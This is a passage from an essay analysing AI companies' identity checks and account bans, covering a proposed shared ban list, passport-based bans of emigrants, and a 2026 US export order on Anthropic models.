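Tying an account to a person at one company does not stop that person from switching to another. In the earlier example, the user of an identity-bound account faced an expected cost of $2,500, assuming no competitor's model was an acceptable substitute. If a competitor offers 95% of the value and switching costs $51, a banned user loses only $301. At a 50% chance of a ban, the expected cost falls to about $150. If AI companies shared a list of banned people and refused to serve anyone on it, the expected cost would return to $2,500.

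Anthropic already gives other companies technical signs of networks of fraudulent accounts. Sharing a list of named people would reveal much more, and it would break a promise, since Anthropic says it shares verification data only with Persona unless the law requires otherwise. The promise also limits how much identity checks can make people fear for their professional licenses. The chemist with two accounts would be deterred if somebody connected one in 25 closed accounts to its owner's license. A company that had seen her passport could easily make that connection, but the licensing body would learn of it only if the company passed on her name.

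A shared list would make mistaken bans much more expensive. An earlier calculation used a hypothetical figure of 168,000 accounts wrongly banned by Anthropic in six months. If each belongs to a different person, who can move to a competitor at a cost of $51, the mistakes cost them about $8.6 million in total. If a shared list shuts them out everywhere and each loses $5,000, the total is $840 million. The list raises the cost of a ban nearly a hundredfold for innocent and guilty people alike, but innocent people are less likely to know how to get around it by buying a false identity.

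A list could still be worthwhile if it covered only serious and deliberate misuse, such as running a fraud or planning an attack. A ban for traveling to an unsupported country should never put someone on it. Companies should add a name only after a person has reviewed the evidence and the user has had a chance to appeal, and should remove it after a fixed time. The National Practitioner Data Bank, the nearest equivalent for physicians, mostly records decisions that boards and hospitals reached through their own procedures.

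### Passports and nationality

Identity checks have drawbacks even when the company makes no mistakes. People confide in chatbots about illness, debt and their marriages, and some would stop if they had to show a passport first. Others have no acceptable document. Persona's collection of passports and faces is also an obvious target for thieves, and people can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password. Stolen documents could even help banned users pass the next company's check, making bans easier to evade when the checks were supposed to make it harder.

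In October 2026, several people complained that they had lost their accounts for showing a valid document. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked users immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's policy restricts where people can use Claude and does not mention citizenship.

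These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had not commented. It may have asked them for ID because it already suspected them of something. The user in Georgia received a letter saying that automated systems had found many signs of violations and that staff had confirmed them, but not what he had done. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, even though China is also unsupported, so Anthropic was probably not banning everyone with a passport from an unsupported country. But if it did treat a passport as evidence of where someone lives, it punished emigrants who had not broken the rule. They would have little chance of fixing the problem, because they would have to show the same passport to verify a new account.

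Nationality had already become an issue in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. As Mayer Brown describes it, the order was an export control and did not require Anthropic to check anyone's identity.

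Anthropic said every customer lost access because it could not block only foreigners at short notice. A later exemption for trusted firms covered only Mythos 5 but included their foreign employees. The Commerce Department ended the whole order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

The order's legal basis was disputed. Mayer Brown points out that the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department the power to regulate remote use, which suggests the bill's supporters doubt the department already has that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

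The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June. They would also have made the order much easier for the government to maintain, because only foreign customers would have lost access.
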